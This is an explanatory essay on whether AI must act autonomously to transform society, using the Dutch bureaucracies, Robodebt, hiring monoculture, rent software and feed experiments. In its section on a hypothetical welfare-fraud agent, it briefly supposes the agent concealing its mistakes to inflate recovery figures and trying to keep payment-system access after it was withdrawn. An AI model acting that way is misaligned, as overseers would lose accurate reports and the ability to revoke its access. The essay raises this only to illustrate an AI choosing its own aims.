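# Does AI need autonomy to transform society, or are automated decisions configured by people enough?

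## What do "autonomy", "human-configured" and "transformation" mean?

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) to score borrowers, rank job applicants, predict illness and pick out welfare claims for investigation. More recently, companies have begun to sell AI agents, which plan and take actions through software tools over many steps. Some writers think AI will change society deeply only once machines act on their own, while others think it already does so through systems whose goals, data and thresholds people fix in advance, because a single setting applies to millions of cases. The disagreement matters for law as well as forecasting, since the two views imply that different people are responsible when something goes wrong. Much of the disagreement arises because writers use a few key words in different senses.

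### What people set when they configure a system

In an automated decision process, software produces or largely determines decisions about people, prices or resources. The technology need not be recent. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) describes their earlier survey of about 50 applications that predict a person's behaviour or future and make decisions about that person accordingly. These include applications that predict criminal risk, insurance risk and child maltreatment. Most use decades-old statistical methods, usually regression on a small set of hand-picked variables.

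A system is human-configured when people set its objective, data, thresholds and scope of use, whether or not anyone checks each decision. In practice that means choosing:

- the objective, which is what the system should predict or maximise;
- the training data, meaning the past cases from which the software derives its pattern;
- the inputs, meaning the facts about a new case that the software receives;
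- the threshold, which is the score at which something happens to somebody;
- the population that the system covers;
- the route of appeal, including who hears a complaint and whether the decision stands in the meantime.

A bad choice on this list can do harm even when the software works as built. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in internal validation. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave physicians far too many false alerts. Narayanan and Kapoor trace the failure to a variable in the training data that recorded whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics. Physicians do this when they suspect sepsis, so the model had partly learned to flag cases they had already spotted.

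### Three senses of autonomy

"Autonomous" can mean that a system acts without a person approving each decision (unattended operation). It can also mean that a system works out its own steps towards a goal someone gave it (choice of means). Finally, it can mean that a system pursues goals no one gave it, or departs from the ones it received (choice of aims).

Human-configured systems can run unattended. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of an agent whose only tool is a calculator. It can do almost nothing, yet it may run all day in the background of an application, processing large numbers of sums without supervision. The paper describes it as high in autonomy but low in agency (the capacity to form and carry out an intention, in a loose sense that can apply to software). If autonomy meant only unattended operation, many ordinary configured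 systems could have it, and the two views would barely differ. The contrast between them therefore lies in who chooses the means and the aims.

Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, are sceptical of the phrase "fully automated" for a related reason. They argue that a person always controls the automation and is responsible for it, and that even a sound definition would not identify the systems that matter most ethically. A risk score that only informs a criminal court may deserve more scrutiny than a program that translates company news unsupervised. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to grade these systems, states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, but "fully autonomous" is ambiguous in the same way. If it only means running unattended, the statement is false, because the calculator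 agent already does so, though it is a trivial case.

The usual safeguard against unattended operation is a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. This requirement doesn't determine who chooses the steps, since an agent could plan a month of work and still wait for approval at every stage.

### Five roles for the user

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment. It cites the levels of driving automation as a later scale that became a basis for regulation. For AI agents, it adopts the scale of Feng and colleagues, who grade autonomy by the role left to the user. They illustrate every level with the same request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the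 United States since 2022.

| User's role | Who plans | How the user steps in | The research request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user | Calls on the agent when needed | The agent suggests search queries and completes lines of code |
| Collaborator | Both | Edits the plan and can take over any task | The user keeps the data analysis and hands over the reading |
| Consultant | The agent, with the user's comments | Gives feedback and can pause the work, but cannot take it over | The agent drops an early data step after the user objects |
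| Approver | The agent | Clears blockers and signs off consequential actions | The agent asks for a password and confirms the report's format |
| Observer | The agent | Reads the logs and holds an emergency off-switch | The agent delivers a finished report with code and charts |

The model, tools and computer stay the same in every row. Feng and colleagues use this to support their main claim, that autonomy is a design decision developers can make separately from capability. They offer a worked example rather than an experiment, and it supports the claim better for capable agents than for weak ones. Developers can plainly make a capable agent ask before it acts, but, as Feng and colleagues accept, they can let a weak agent run alone only on simple, well-bounded tasks. At least one large enterprise separates autonomy from capability in its internal rules. Under the framework in *Separating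 Capability from Permission* (2026), an assessment of what an agent can do informs, but does not determine, how much autonomy it may have.

The scale has two drawbacks for this dispute. First, it combines two senses of autonomy, because a user who moves down the table gives up planning and approving more or less at once. It also leaves out the choice of aims, since even an agent whose user only observes is carrying out somebody's request. Second, it covers only the user, whom Feng and colleagues define as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workplace AI, objects that the person using a system may not be the one who chose its level of autonomy, gains from it or bears institutional responsibility for the consequences. The people the system makes decisions about may not be users at all.

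### One fraud flag, built three ways

A hypothetical welfare office with a million claimants wants to find fraudulent claims. It could use any of three ordinary designs.

The office could start with a fixed rule, written by an official, that tells the software to flag any claim in which declared earnings fall more than a certain sum below the tax record. People have chosen everything, including the logic. The software can still apply the rule overnight and stop payments by morning without anyone looking at a file. A claimant who asks why their payment stopped can get an exact answer.

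Next the office trains a model. Narayanan and Kapoor describe progress in computing as a ladder of generality, on which each rung reduces the effort needed to get a computer to do something new. Machine learning is the rung at which programmers collect examples instead of writing the logic. The office's analysts gather old investigations, label each one as fraud or not, and let the software fit a formula that turns a claimant's details into a score. No official decided that a recent change of address should count against someone, and perhaps nobody knows that it does. People still decide what counted as fraud in the old files, which details go in, and where the cut-off lies. If the office investigates the top 2% of scores, 20,000 people receive a letter, and another 10,000 do if a manager moves the cut-off to 3%. The model only produces a number and has no steps of its own to choose, so autonomy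 has barely increased. But part of the criterion now comes from the data, and an official may be unable to explain it.

With an agent, the office sets a goal, such as finding and resolving probable overpayments in a caseload, and provides access to databases, letters and the payment system. The agent has choice of means: it works out which records to compare, whether to write to an employer, and when it has enough evidence to act. People still decide the goal, the tools, the limits on each tool and the points at which the agent must stop and ask. Depending on these decisions, the caseworker could have any of the five roles above. But people no longer decide the sequence of actions that a particular claimant goes through.

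The agent would depart further from human configuration if it chose its own aims. For example, it might conceal its mistakes to keep its recovery figures high, or try to keep its access to the payment system after the office had withdrawn it. The line between choosing aims and choosing means is blurred, because any long plan contains sub-goals that nobody listed. A rough test is whether the people who set the goal would accept the sub-goal as a way of serving it.

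### Three grades of transformation

"Transform" is at least as slippery as "autonomous", and it can refer to changes of very different size.

The smallest of them is institutional reorganisation, in which agencies, employers, courts or firms change how they reach decisions, who reaches them, and what the people affected can contest. Technologies with no autonomy have led to this kind of change. Narayanan and Kapoor note that electric power brought factory owners little benefit until they redesigned their factories' layout around production lines and changed how they organised work and hired staff.

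A larger grade of transformation is growth on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The usual reference is *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which Holden Karnofsky wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2016. He defines transformative AI as AI that sets off a transition "comparable to (or more significant than)" the Industrial Revolution or the much earlier shift to farming. Because that leaves much to judgement, he adds a more detailed definition, which a system can meet in any of three ways. It could do, unaided, everything that human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. It could perform, unaided and at a cost similar to employing people, the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs or more than half of all wages in 2016. Or it could be an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous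 weapons, that becomes the main driver of the transition.

The word "unaided" commits the definition to autonomy less than it seems to. Karnofsky explains that, in the scientific case, systems able to work unaided might work alongside people and might make faster progress that way. He is testing what a system could do, and leaves open how people would deploy it. He does not mention independence in the surveillance case, where a leap comes simply from needing less labour to interpret large amounts of data. A human-configured system might achieve that, though he adds that whether it would count as transformation depends on how it played out.

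*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) says it is far from obvious what would have to happen for an advance in AI to count as "comparable to the industrial revolution". In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser tries to pin down the size by charting six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change after the first Industrial Revolution is much larger than the one around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, either world war, or what people call the second and third industrial revolutions. He warns that people who talk of a "4th industrial revolution" typically mean something far smaller than transformative AI. Size matters here because the two sides can appear to agree while expecting changes of different sizes. In Persuasion's 2026 interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*,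 Narayanan expects a transformation "perhaps on the scale of electricity, the various industrial revolutions". Electrification belongs to the second industrial revolution, so a change of that size could fall well short of Karnofsky's threshold.

The most serious grade is a lasting catastrophe, meaning harm from which humanity does not recover, such as extinction or people permanently losing the ability to govern themselves. It differs from the other two grades in kind as well as size, and it could happen without any growth.

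### Responsibility, accountability and liability

In everyday speech, "responsible" can refer to moral responsibility, accountability or liability, which can fall on different people. Someone is morally responsible for an outcome if their choices contributed to it in a way that makes praise or blame fair. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm.

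For Loi and Spielkamp, accountability requires a responsible party who is able and willing to give reasons to someone entitled to ask for them, and who is open to sanction, which they read broadly to include blame or lost customers. They show that some of these conditions can be met without the others, using the example of a public employee who ranks job applicants with rating software. Her managers press her to rely on the software, give her too little time to do otherwise, and have not trained her in its limits. Asked for her reasons, she says truthfully that the rating seemed the fairest method available. This answer is worthless because the software did not suit that post, which she had no way of knowing. Her managers could say more, but they may not owe the applicant an explanation. This is an instance of the problem of many hands, the difficulty of holding anyone responsible when many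 people contributed to an outcome.

In the welfare office, the manager who moved the cut-off from 2% to 3% is responsible for 10,000 extra investigations, but the head of the agency may have to account for them to a legislature or an ombudsman. Depending on the law and the contract, compensation might come from the agency as deployer (the organisation that puts a system to use) or from the developer that built the system.

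### Who holds which view

Narayanan and Kapoor present AI as a tool that people can and should keep under their control. They call it a "normal technology", a category that includes electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean minor. They use the phrase to describe current AI, predict its foreseeable future and prescribe how to treat it. In their central argument, they distinguish AI methods, such as a new kind of model, from the applications that companies build with them and the adoption of those applications by people and organisations. Each moves at its own speed, and a breakthrough in methods has little effect on society until applications and adoption catch up. They therefore expect large effects, spread over decades. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they restate their core claim that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when developers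 create it, so there are many points at which to intervene.

Narayanan and Kapoor's position is close to the view that configured systems are enough. They agree that society can change deeply before machines act for themselves. But they also think that high-stakes uses of advanced AI spread slowly, and they don't go as far as people who believe automated scoring has already remade society.

The best-known statement of the opposing view is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors also published in April 2025. They expect progress to accelerate sharply around the time that AI systems automate AI research, and the world to be radically transformed within about a decade after that. Later that year the two groups wrote a joint piece in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They define "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as systems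 that can learn, adapt, generalise, operate autonomously and coordinate with one another at least as well as top humans. Both groups accept that AI is broadly a normal technology before that point, and that strong AGI deployed within the next decade would not be. They disagree about whether it is coming. Narayanan and Kapoor think that building it would require a long feedback loop with the real world, while three of the *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan still held that his framework applies unless there is a discontinuity, and named recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as one candidate.

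That definition combines autonomy with several kinds of ability. So when this camp ties the decisive change to autonomous AI, much of the claim is about capability, and about AI choosing its own means over long stretches of work. If Feng and colleagues are right, a company could own such a system and still require it to seek approval. The *AI 2027* side doubts that such arrangements would hold. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, rejects the thesis that control is enough without alignment, which means training systems to behave in line with people's values and expectations. That objection is about AI choosing its own aims, and it has force only if highly capable systems would come to pursue aims other than those people gave them.

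## How can systems that follow people's settings change a society?

The claim that configured systems are enough to transform society depends on a change in where organisations make their decisions. That change began decades before machine learning reached government offices. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, traced it through two Dutch agencies. They began with the "street-level bureaucrat", a public employee who deals with citizens directly and has real discretion over what each one gets. Under the old system of student grants, officials estimated the income of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, rang students to ask how they were getting on, and sometimes gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone with a car could pay for their own education.

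The student grants department began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store files and print letters. Automating one step forced the department to standardise the step before it, because software needs fixed categories to fill in a template. By the early 1980s officials did little more than press a button to accept the computer's proposal. A 1986 law then specified the assessment in detail. Staff typed in the forms, the software produced the decision, and a person assessed an application only if the student lodged a formal objection. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. It develops into a system-level bureaucracy, in which applicants enter their own data and no employee handles individual cases. The hundreds of case managers disappear, and the system's designers matter most.

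Dutch officials also lost discretion over speeding fines. Until 1990, a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver showed that a road sign had been missing. The Netherlands then moved traffic offences from criminal to administrative law. Now a camera photographs the number plate and a central agency's computer issues the fine. The amount depends on the excess speed regardless of the circumstances, and the law no longer allows a reduction for a missing sign.

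The designers of such a system still exercise discretion. They decide what a vague legal term will mean in code, and their reading applies to everyone the rule covers, whereas a single official's misreading would affect only that official's caseload. In the student grants system, the designers turned the rules on travel expenses into an algorithm, and an administrative court later rejected their interpretation.

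Bovens and Zouridis see gains in this as well as losses. Software cannot look out of the window for a car, and they cite research in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems fully supported them. They limit their claim to "decision-making factories", large agencies that process thousands of similar cases under if-then rules, and leave open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) later described organisations of this type that now also use data science to decide how to allocate their resources and where to intervene.

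### When one more decision costs almost nothing

Once a rule is in software, applying it to another person costs very little, so an organisation can afford to check everyone. The number of people it wrongs is then a simple product:

wrongful decisions = innocent cases × false-positive rate

The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that a system wrongly flags. In the hypothetical welfare office with a million claimants, 2% have claimed dishonestly. If caseworkers can examine only 20,000 files a year, picked at random, about 19,600 of those files belong to honest people, and a false-positive rate of 1% produces about 196 wrongful accusations. Software with the same error rate can examine all million files, and it wrongly flags 1% of the 980,000 honest claimants, or 9,800 people. This fiftyfold increase comes entirely from the number of files examined.

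Many of the software's flags can also be wrong even when its false-positive rate is low. If it catches 80% of the dishonest claims, it flags 16,000 people correctly, so 38% of its 25,800 flags are mistakes. If only 0.5% of claimants were dishonest, it would flag 9,950 honest people and 4,000 dishonest ones, so 71% of its flags would be mistakes. A manager who knew only that it wrongly flags 1 honest person in 100 might reasonably think it safe.

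Software also repeats its errors. A claimant who gets an unsympathetic caseworker may do better with the next one, but the same program gives the same answer to the same facts, so applying again does not help until somebody fixes the fault. A single fix then corrects every later decision.

Contesting a decision still takes about as much effort as it ever did. Each person has to notice the mistake, understand the rule, find old documents and wait. The Dutch collection agency at first left its telephone number off the penalty notice. People may not even know that software made the decision. In October 2025 Australia's information commissioner reviewed 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed doing so, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*. One agency stated that it used no AI without human oversight, but its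 online portal calculated fees automatically, as an official document confirmed. If a wrongful demand is for A$300 and fighting it would take three days off work, many people will sensibly pay, and the organisation won't find out from them that its setting is wrong.

### When several organisations share one system

A setting has an even greater effect when several organisations use it. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 20% of suitable candidates. If their errors are independent, all five will reject 0.2⁵ of suitable candidates, or 32 in every 100,000. If they all use one system with the same settings, they will make the same errors, and all five will reject 20,000 in every 100,000.

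Suitable candidates average one wrongful rejection each, whether employers' errors are shared or independent. Shared errors fall on the same people, so 80% of suitable candidates have no wrongful rejections, compared with 33% when errors are independent. Even if the errors came from a common source only one time in ten and were independent otherwise, about 2% of suitable candidates would be wrongly rejected by every employer, more than sixty times the rate with fully independent errors.

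Researchers call this reliance on the same or similar algorithms "algorithmic monoculture". An early formal treatment, Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), showed that it carries risks even when nothing unexpected disrupts the shared system. Two employers who use the same fairly accurate algorithm can together hire worse people than two who rely on separate, less accurate judgements, because the second employer gets no independent assessment of the candidates the first passed over. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) explains that monocultures arise because most decision-makers lack the resources to build their own systems and so buy from the same vendors.

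Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that monoculture raises the risk of systemic exclusion, although Raghavan co-wrote the earlier model. They argue that somebody could combine many different algorithms into a single "ensemble" for everyone to share, and that it would perform at least as well as the separate algorithms did. A majority vote is one simple ensemble. If the five employers all adopt the majority verdict of five independent systems, a suitable candidate fails only when at least three of the systems wrongly reject them.

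| | Five separate systems | One shared system | One shared majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable candidates rejected by all five employers | 0.032% | 20% | 5.8% |
| Suitable candidates rejected by none | 33% | 80% | 94% |
| Average wrongful rejections per suitable candidate | 1 | 1 | 0.29 |

The majority vote spares most people a wrongful rejection, but it still excludes far more suitable candidates from every employer than five separate systems would. If the employers instead agreed to reject only the candidates whom all five systems reject, wrongful exclusion would fall back to 0.032%, but more unsuitable candidates would get through. The number of people a shared system excludes therefore depends on its error rate and the rule for combining verdicts, both of which people choose.

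*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzes records of about 4.2 million real job applications, submitted by 3.4 million people to 156 employers that used the vendor pymetrics between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in the vendor's database. A score below 0.5 meant "do not recommend". Employers influenced their models mainly by choosing which employees to use as examples.

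Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. The average position rejected 41.8% of applications, so if rejections were independent, a crude estimate is that about 3% and 0.02% would have got none. Bommasani and colleagues used a better baseline, built from the rejection rates of individual positions, and found that more people were rejected by every position than it predicted, however many they applied to. Shared models explain little of this excess, since only 42 models served more than one company and few applicants were assessed by the same model twice. But the vendor reused a person's game results for 330 days, and its models may have weighted those results in similar ways.

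The cause of the excess is unclear. For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US firms, and found that rejections closely matched the independent baseline. But the experimenters had made their fictitious candidates about equally appealing, whereas real candidates differ, and some would do badly with any assessor. Bommasani and colleagues also did not test whether the games predict performance at work, so we cannot tell from their data how many of the total rejections were mistakes.

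None of the 939 applicants tested was rejected by all 495 of the vendor's models, and even the least favoured got a recommendation from 52 of them. But applicants needed to submit 25 applications to bring their chance of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had been independent. That longer search is a serious hardship for someone out of work.

The same data show that a vendor's totals can hide the effects of its individual settings. US regulators look more closely when one group's selection rate is below four fifths of the most selected group's. Every racial group passed this test across all positions combined, but the researchers found that 10.6% of positions failed it for Black applicants when checked separately, even though the vendor tried to remove such differences from every model. Matching the most selected group's rate in the failing positions would have added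 11,513 recommendations for Black applicants and 29,320 for Asian applicants.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used division as its central setting, so it did not need machine learning. The Department of Human Services developed the scheme to recover welfare overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the country's financial regulator. The department compared each person's tax office income records with the income they had reported while on benefits. Where the two differed and it had no better evidence, it spread the tax office's annual figure evenly over the year's fortnights and recalculated what the person should have received.

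Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight from July to December, then stops work and claims a benefit from January to June, truthfully reporting no earnings. Averaging spreads her A$13,000 over 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden A$500 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefit. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150, she seems to owe A$175 a fortnight, or A$2,275 in total. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the scheme for the official inquiry, wrote in Austaxpolicy that averaging assumed stable earnings all year, which is unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, especially students. He told ANU Reporter that when he noticed the problem in 2017, he thought "they can't possibly have done that".

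According to the Federal Court of Australia in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully asserted at least A$1.763 billion in debts against about 433,000 people under Robodebt, Australia's automated debt scheme. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, partly through private debt collectors. Before automation, staff made about 20,000 interventions a year, according to the law-firm blog Sydney Criminal Lawyers, a weak source for the figure. At that pace, staff would have needed more than twenty years to reach as many people as Robodebt did.

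The false-positive formula understates what went wrong here because it counts only the mistakes a system makes in applying a sound criterion. The government admitted in court that it had no proper legal basis for debts based on averaging, so those debts were invalid even where the person had received too much. The scheme drew heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but ministers and officials kept it going until November 2019, according to the summary of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. In 2020 the government reduced all the averaged debts to zero.

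Establishing who was accountable for Robodebt has taken longer than the scheme lasted. The first class action ended in 2021 with a payment of A$112 million and declarations that some of the decisions were invalid, the Human Rights Law Centre reported. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) contained 57 recommendations. In a preface reprinted by Tasmanian Times, Commissioner Catherine Holmes called averaging income without other evidence "patently unreliable" and wrote that she was startled by the many other ways the scheme had failed the public interest.

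Her inquiry also uncovered evidence that the claimants' lawyers had not seen when they settled, and two members of the class appealed in 2024 on that ground. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) describes the new agreement, under which the government pays a further A$548.5 million without admitting liability. Of this, A$475 million is compensation, including A$71.25 million that the applicants sought for the company that funded the case, and the rest covers legal and administrative costs. People can claim for psychiatric illness, and a separate category covers those close to someone who died if a debt materially contributed to the death.

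Attorney-General Michelle Rowland said in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement* that the agreement would be the largest class action settlement in Australian history if the court approved it. The court approved it on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia, the government's payments agency. The claimants' lawyers expect to start making fixed payments in October 2026 and individually assessed ones in mid-2028, nearly nine years after averaging stopped.

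Individuals have faced fewer consequences than the state. Holmes's commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which took up the matter only after a former High Court judge had reconsidered it, according to Monash Lens. In March 2026 the NACC found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four had not. It found that Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials at another department who were preparing a Cabinet submission in 2015, and that Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) explains that the commission referred neither of them to prosecutors because key admissions are inadmissible in criminal proceedings and the remaining evidence was insufficient. Both findings concern what an official told another public body about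 the scheme. Choosing a bad formula is not in itself corrupt, and the state, and therefore the taxpayer, has paid for that choice.

The Dutch cabinet resigned in January 2021 over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, often demanding back whole years of benefits over small paperwork errors. A risk model helped select applications for staff to inspect, partly based on whether the applicant held Dutch nationality. Software caused only part of the damage, since officials imposed the ruinous all-or-nothing recoveries under a strict reading of the law that the courts upheld for years. Five months after the resignation, Australian opposition politician Bill Shorten complained that his country's government had not sacked or demoted a single minister over Robodebt.

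### A proxy for illness

The setting in the health-needs case looked harmless. US hospitals and insurers use commercial software to find patients who would benefit from extra care, such as a dedicated nurse and more appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, published in 2019 by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, examined one widely used product at a large teaching hospital. The paper cited industry estimates that such tools assess about 200 million Americans a year.

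The developer had set the software to predict each patient's future medical costs, as a stand-in for how ill the patient would be. It did not use race as an input. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care, so even accurate cost predictions understated Black patients' needs relative to those of white patients. At the score that triggered automatic referral to the programme, Black patients had about 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this gap would raise the Black share of those referred from 17.7% to 46.5%.

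Much of the bias depended on one setting, which was what the software predicted. When the researchers worked with the developer to make it predict a mixture of health and cost, their measure of bias fell by 84%, though nobody retrained a physician or changed the programme itself. New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to the developer's parent company demanding that it investigate, and the main result was a correction rather than compensation. Patients whom the software passed over had no decision letter to contest, and probably never knew the programme existed.

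### Rents set from a common pool

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends a rent for each flat in a landlord's buildings. The US Justice Department and eight states sued it in August 2024, and later added six large landlords as defendants. They alleged that competing landlords gave the software confidential lease data, which it pooled to recommend rents to all of them. Landlords could refuse a recommendation. The plaintiffs also alleged, however, that the software had a feature that automatically accepted recommendations within limits the landlord had set, and that RealPage's advisers pressed landlords' staff to follow its prices.

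The danger of shared rent-setting software is that it can coordinate landlords' prices even when it makes no errors. Competition law would ordinarily apply if rival landlords met to exchange confidential figures and agree on rents. A shared program can have a similar effect while each landlord deals only with a supplier. The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated in December 2024 that the practice cost affected tenants an average of $70 a month, or $3.8 billion in total in 2023, which implies about 4.5 million homes. That estimate depends on separating collusion from better pricing. Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim found evidence of coordination among users of such software, but also found that these users cut rents faster in downturns and raised them faster in booms.

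RealPage denied wrongdoing. Under a settlement the Justice Department proposed in November 2025, the company would stop using rivals' confidential data to set current rents, train its models on such data only if it was at least 12 months old, and accept a monitor. It would not have to pay anything or admit wrongdoing. In separate private litigation, more than two dozen landlords agreed to pay tenants over $140 million. The government concentrated on how RealPage had configured the software, while the money came from landlords who used it.

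### Social media ranking

Feeds reach more people than any of these systems, and their effects are the hardest to measure. The software that orders posts learns from users' behaviour, but people decide what it should reward. The Washington Post reported in 2021 that Facebook began giving emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like" in 2017, and later cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, such systems also depend on hand-written business logic and other components that can amount to around a million lines of code.

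The first large experiments suggested that ranking had little effect on politics. During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to give consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. The users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not measurably change. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to deactivate Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the vote, which also had almost no effect on polarisation.

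Two later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects. In one, published in *Science* in November 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues worked without the company's help. They gave 1,256 volunteers a browser extension that used a language model to identify posts expressing hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, and moved those posts up or down the feed. After ten days during the 2024 campaign, people who saw fewer such posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder. The researchers compared the shift to roughly three years of change nationwide.

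In a 2023 experiment, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 US users of X to the ranked feed or the chronological one for seven weeks. People who switched to the ranked feed moved towards more conservative positions on several issues, including the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations of Donald Trump. Those who switched away from it did not move back. The ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after leaving it. Neither switch changed which party people identified with.

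This asymmetry may explain the earlier results. An experiment that turns ranking off studies people whom the feed has already influenced, so finding no change does not prove that ranking never had an effect. All four experiments also changed the feeds of scattered individuals while the rest of society stayed the same. If ranking leads newspapers and politicians to write angrier posts, both the treated and untreated groups are exposed to the effects, so comparing the groups cannot reveal them. European law now requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling, but it is difficult to hold anyone accountable for political damage that nobody can measure.

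### Transformed society, or serious harm within sectors?

The Dutch agencies are better evidence of institutional transformation than any of the scandals. They replaced their case managers with designers, the legislature wrote rules that software could apply, and drivers could no longer argue about a missing sign. These changes lasted, and they didn't require a breakdown. Hiring may have changed in a similar way. Bommasani and colleagues cite a figure that more than 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants, although this covers everything from simple filters to trained models.

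Institutions that can find and undo a bad setting still control it, even if they are slow. Robodebt did grave harm to hundreds of thousands of people, but it stayed within one country's benefits system, and courts, journalists and an inquiry eventually forced the government to reverse it. The developer of the health software could change its target. Narayanan and Kapoor give a similar example from finance. After the 2010 "Flash Crash", in which automated trading is thought to have played a part, regulators introduced new curbs such as circuit breakers that halt trading. But all these cases came to light because something went wrong, so we cannot infer from them how often configured systems do harm, or how often they replace an official who would have noticed the problem.

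Narayanan and Kapoor observe that most predictive decision systems use decades-old statistics. This confirms that a system can decide important things about millions of people without choosing its own means or aims. But it also makes these cases poor evidence that advances in AI are remaking society. A government could have run Robodebt on the computers of the 1980s, given a digital link to the tax records and a willingness to send letters without checking them. People who cite such systems as proof that AI has already transformed society are making an older claim about automated bureaucracy, which may be true.

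Looking at one sector at a time could plausibly understate the total effect, which would support the stronger claim. The same person may encounter a hiring model, a rent recommendation, a benefits check and a ranked feed in a single month, and a low score in one may worsen the inputs to the next. *Algorithmic Pluralism* makes a similar argument, describing shared systems as bottlenecks that can close off many paths at once. But none of these studies followed people across sectors, and even the hiring data cover only one vendor. None of the four cases involves growth on the scale of the Industrial Revolution or harm from which a society could not recover. The feed is the most likely exception on harm, because it could weaken the public debate that a society relies on to discover and correct its other mistakes, but the experiments so far are too short and too small to settle whether it does.

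## Does much faster economic growth require taking people out of the work?

The case for autonomy is strongest when the transformation is economic growth. According to one strand of growth economics, systems like Robodebt or the hiring models would not make a whole economy grow much faster. Output depends on many tasks, and the tasks left to people limit the total however fast machines perform the others.

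### How the slowest tasks limit output

Suppose a journey consists of an hour's walk followed by an hour on a train. Even an instant train would only halve the travel time, because the walk would still take an hour. The walk is a weak link, a task that output depends on and that doing more of other tasks cannot replace.

Task-based models apply this idea to a whole economy. They divide production into tasks that people or machines can perform, and combine the results using an elasticity of substitution, written σ. This measures how easily plenty of one task makes up for a shortage of another. At σ = 0 the tasks form a fixed recipe. At 1 or above, an unlimited supply of any one task makes total output unlimited. In between, every task is essential, though firms can stretch a scarce one to some extent. The usual equation is:

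Y^r = a₁X₁^r + a₂X₂^r + …, where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is total output, each X is the amount of one task, and each a is that task's weight. When σ is below 1, r is negative, so a task's term shrinks as its supply grows and vanishes when the supply is unlimited. In a competitive market, each term's fraction of the total equals that task's share of costs. If a group of tasks with cost share s becomes unlimited, the right-hand side therefore falls to 1 − s of its old value, which gives:

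new output ÷ old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

When σ = 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the formula matches the train journey, where halving the time doubles the speed. The table shows new output as a multiple of old output.

| Share of costs made unlimited | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
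| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

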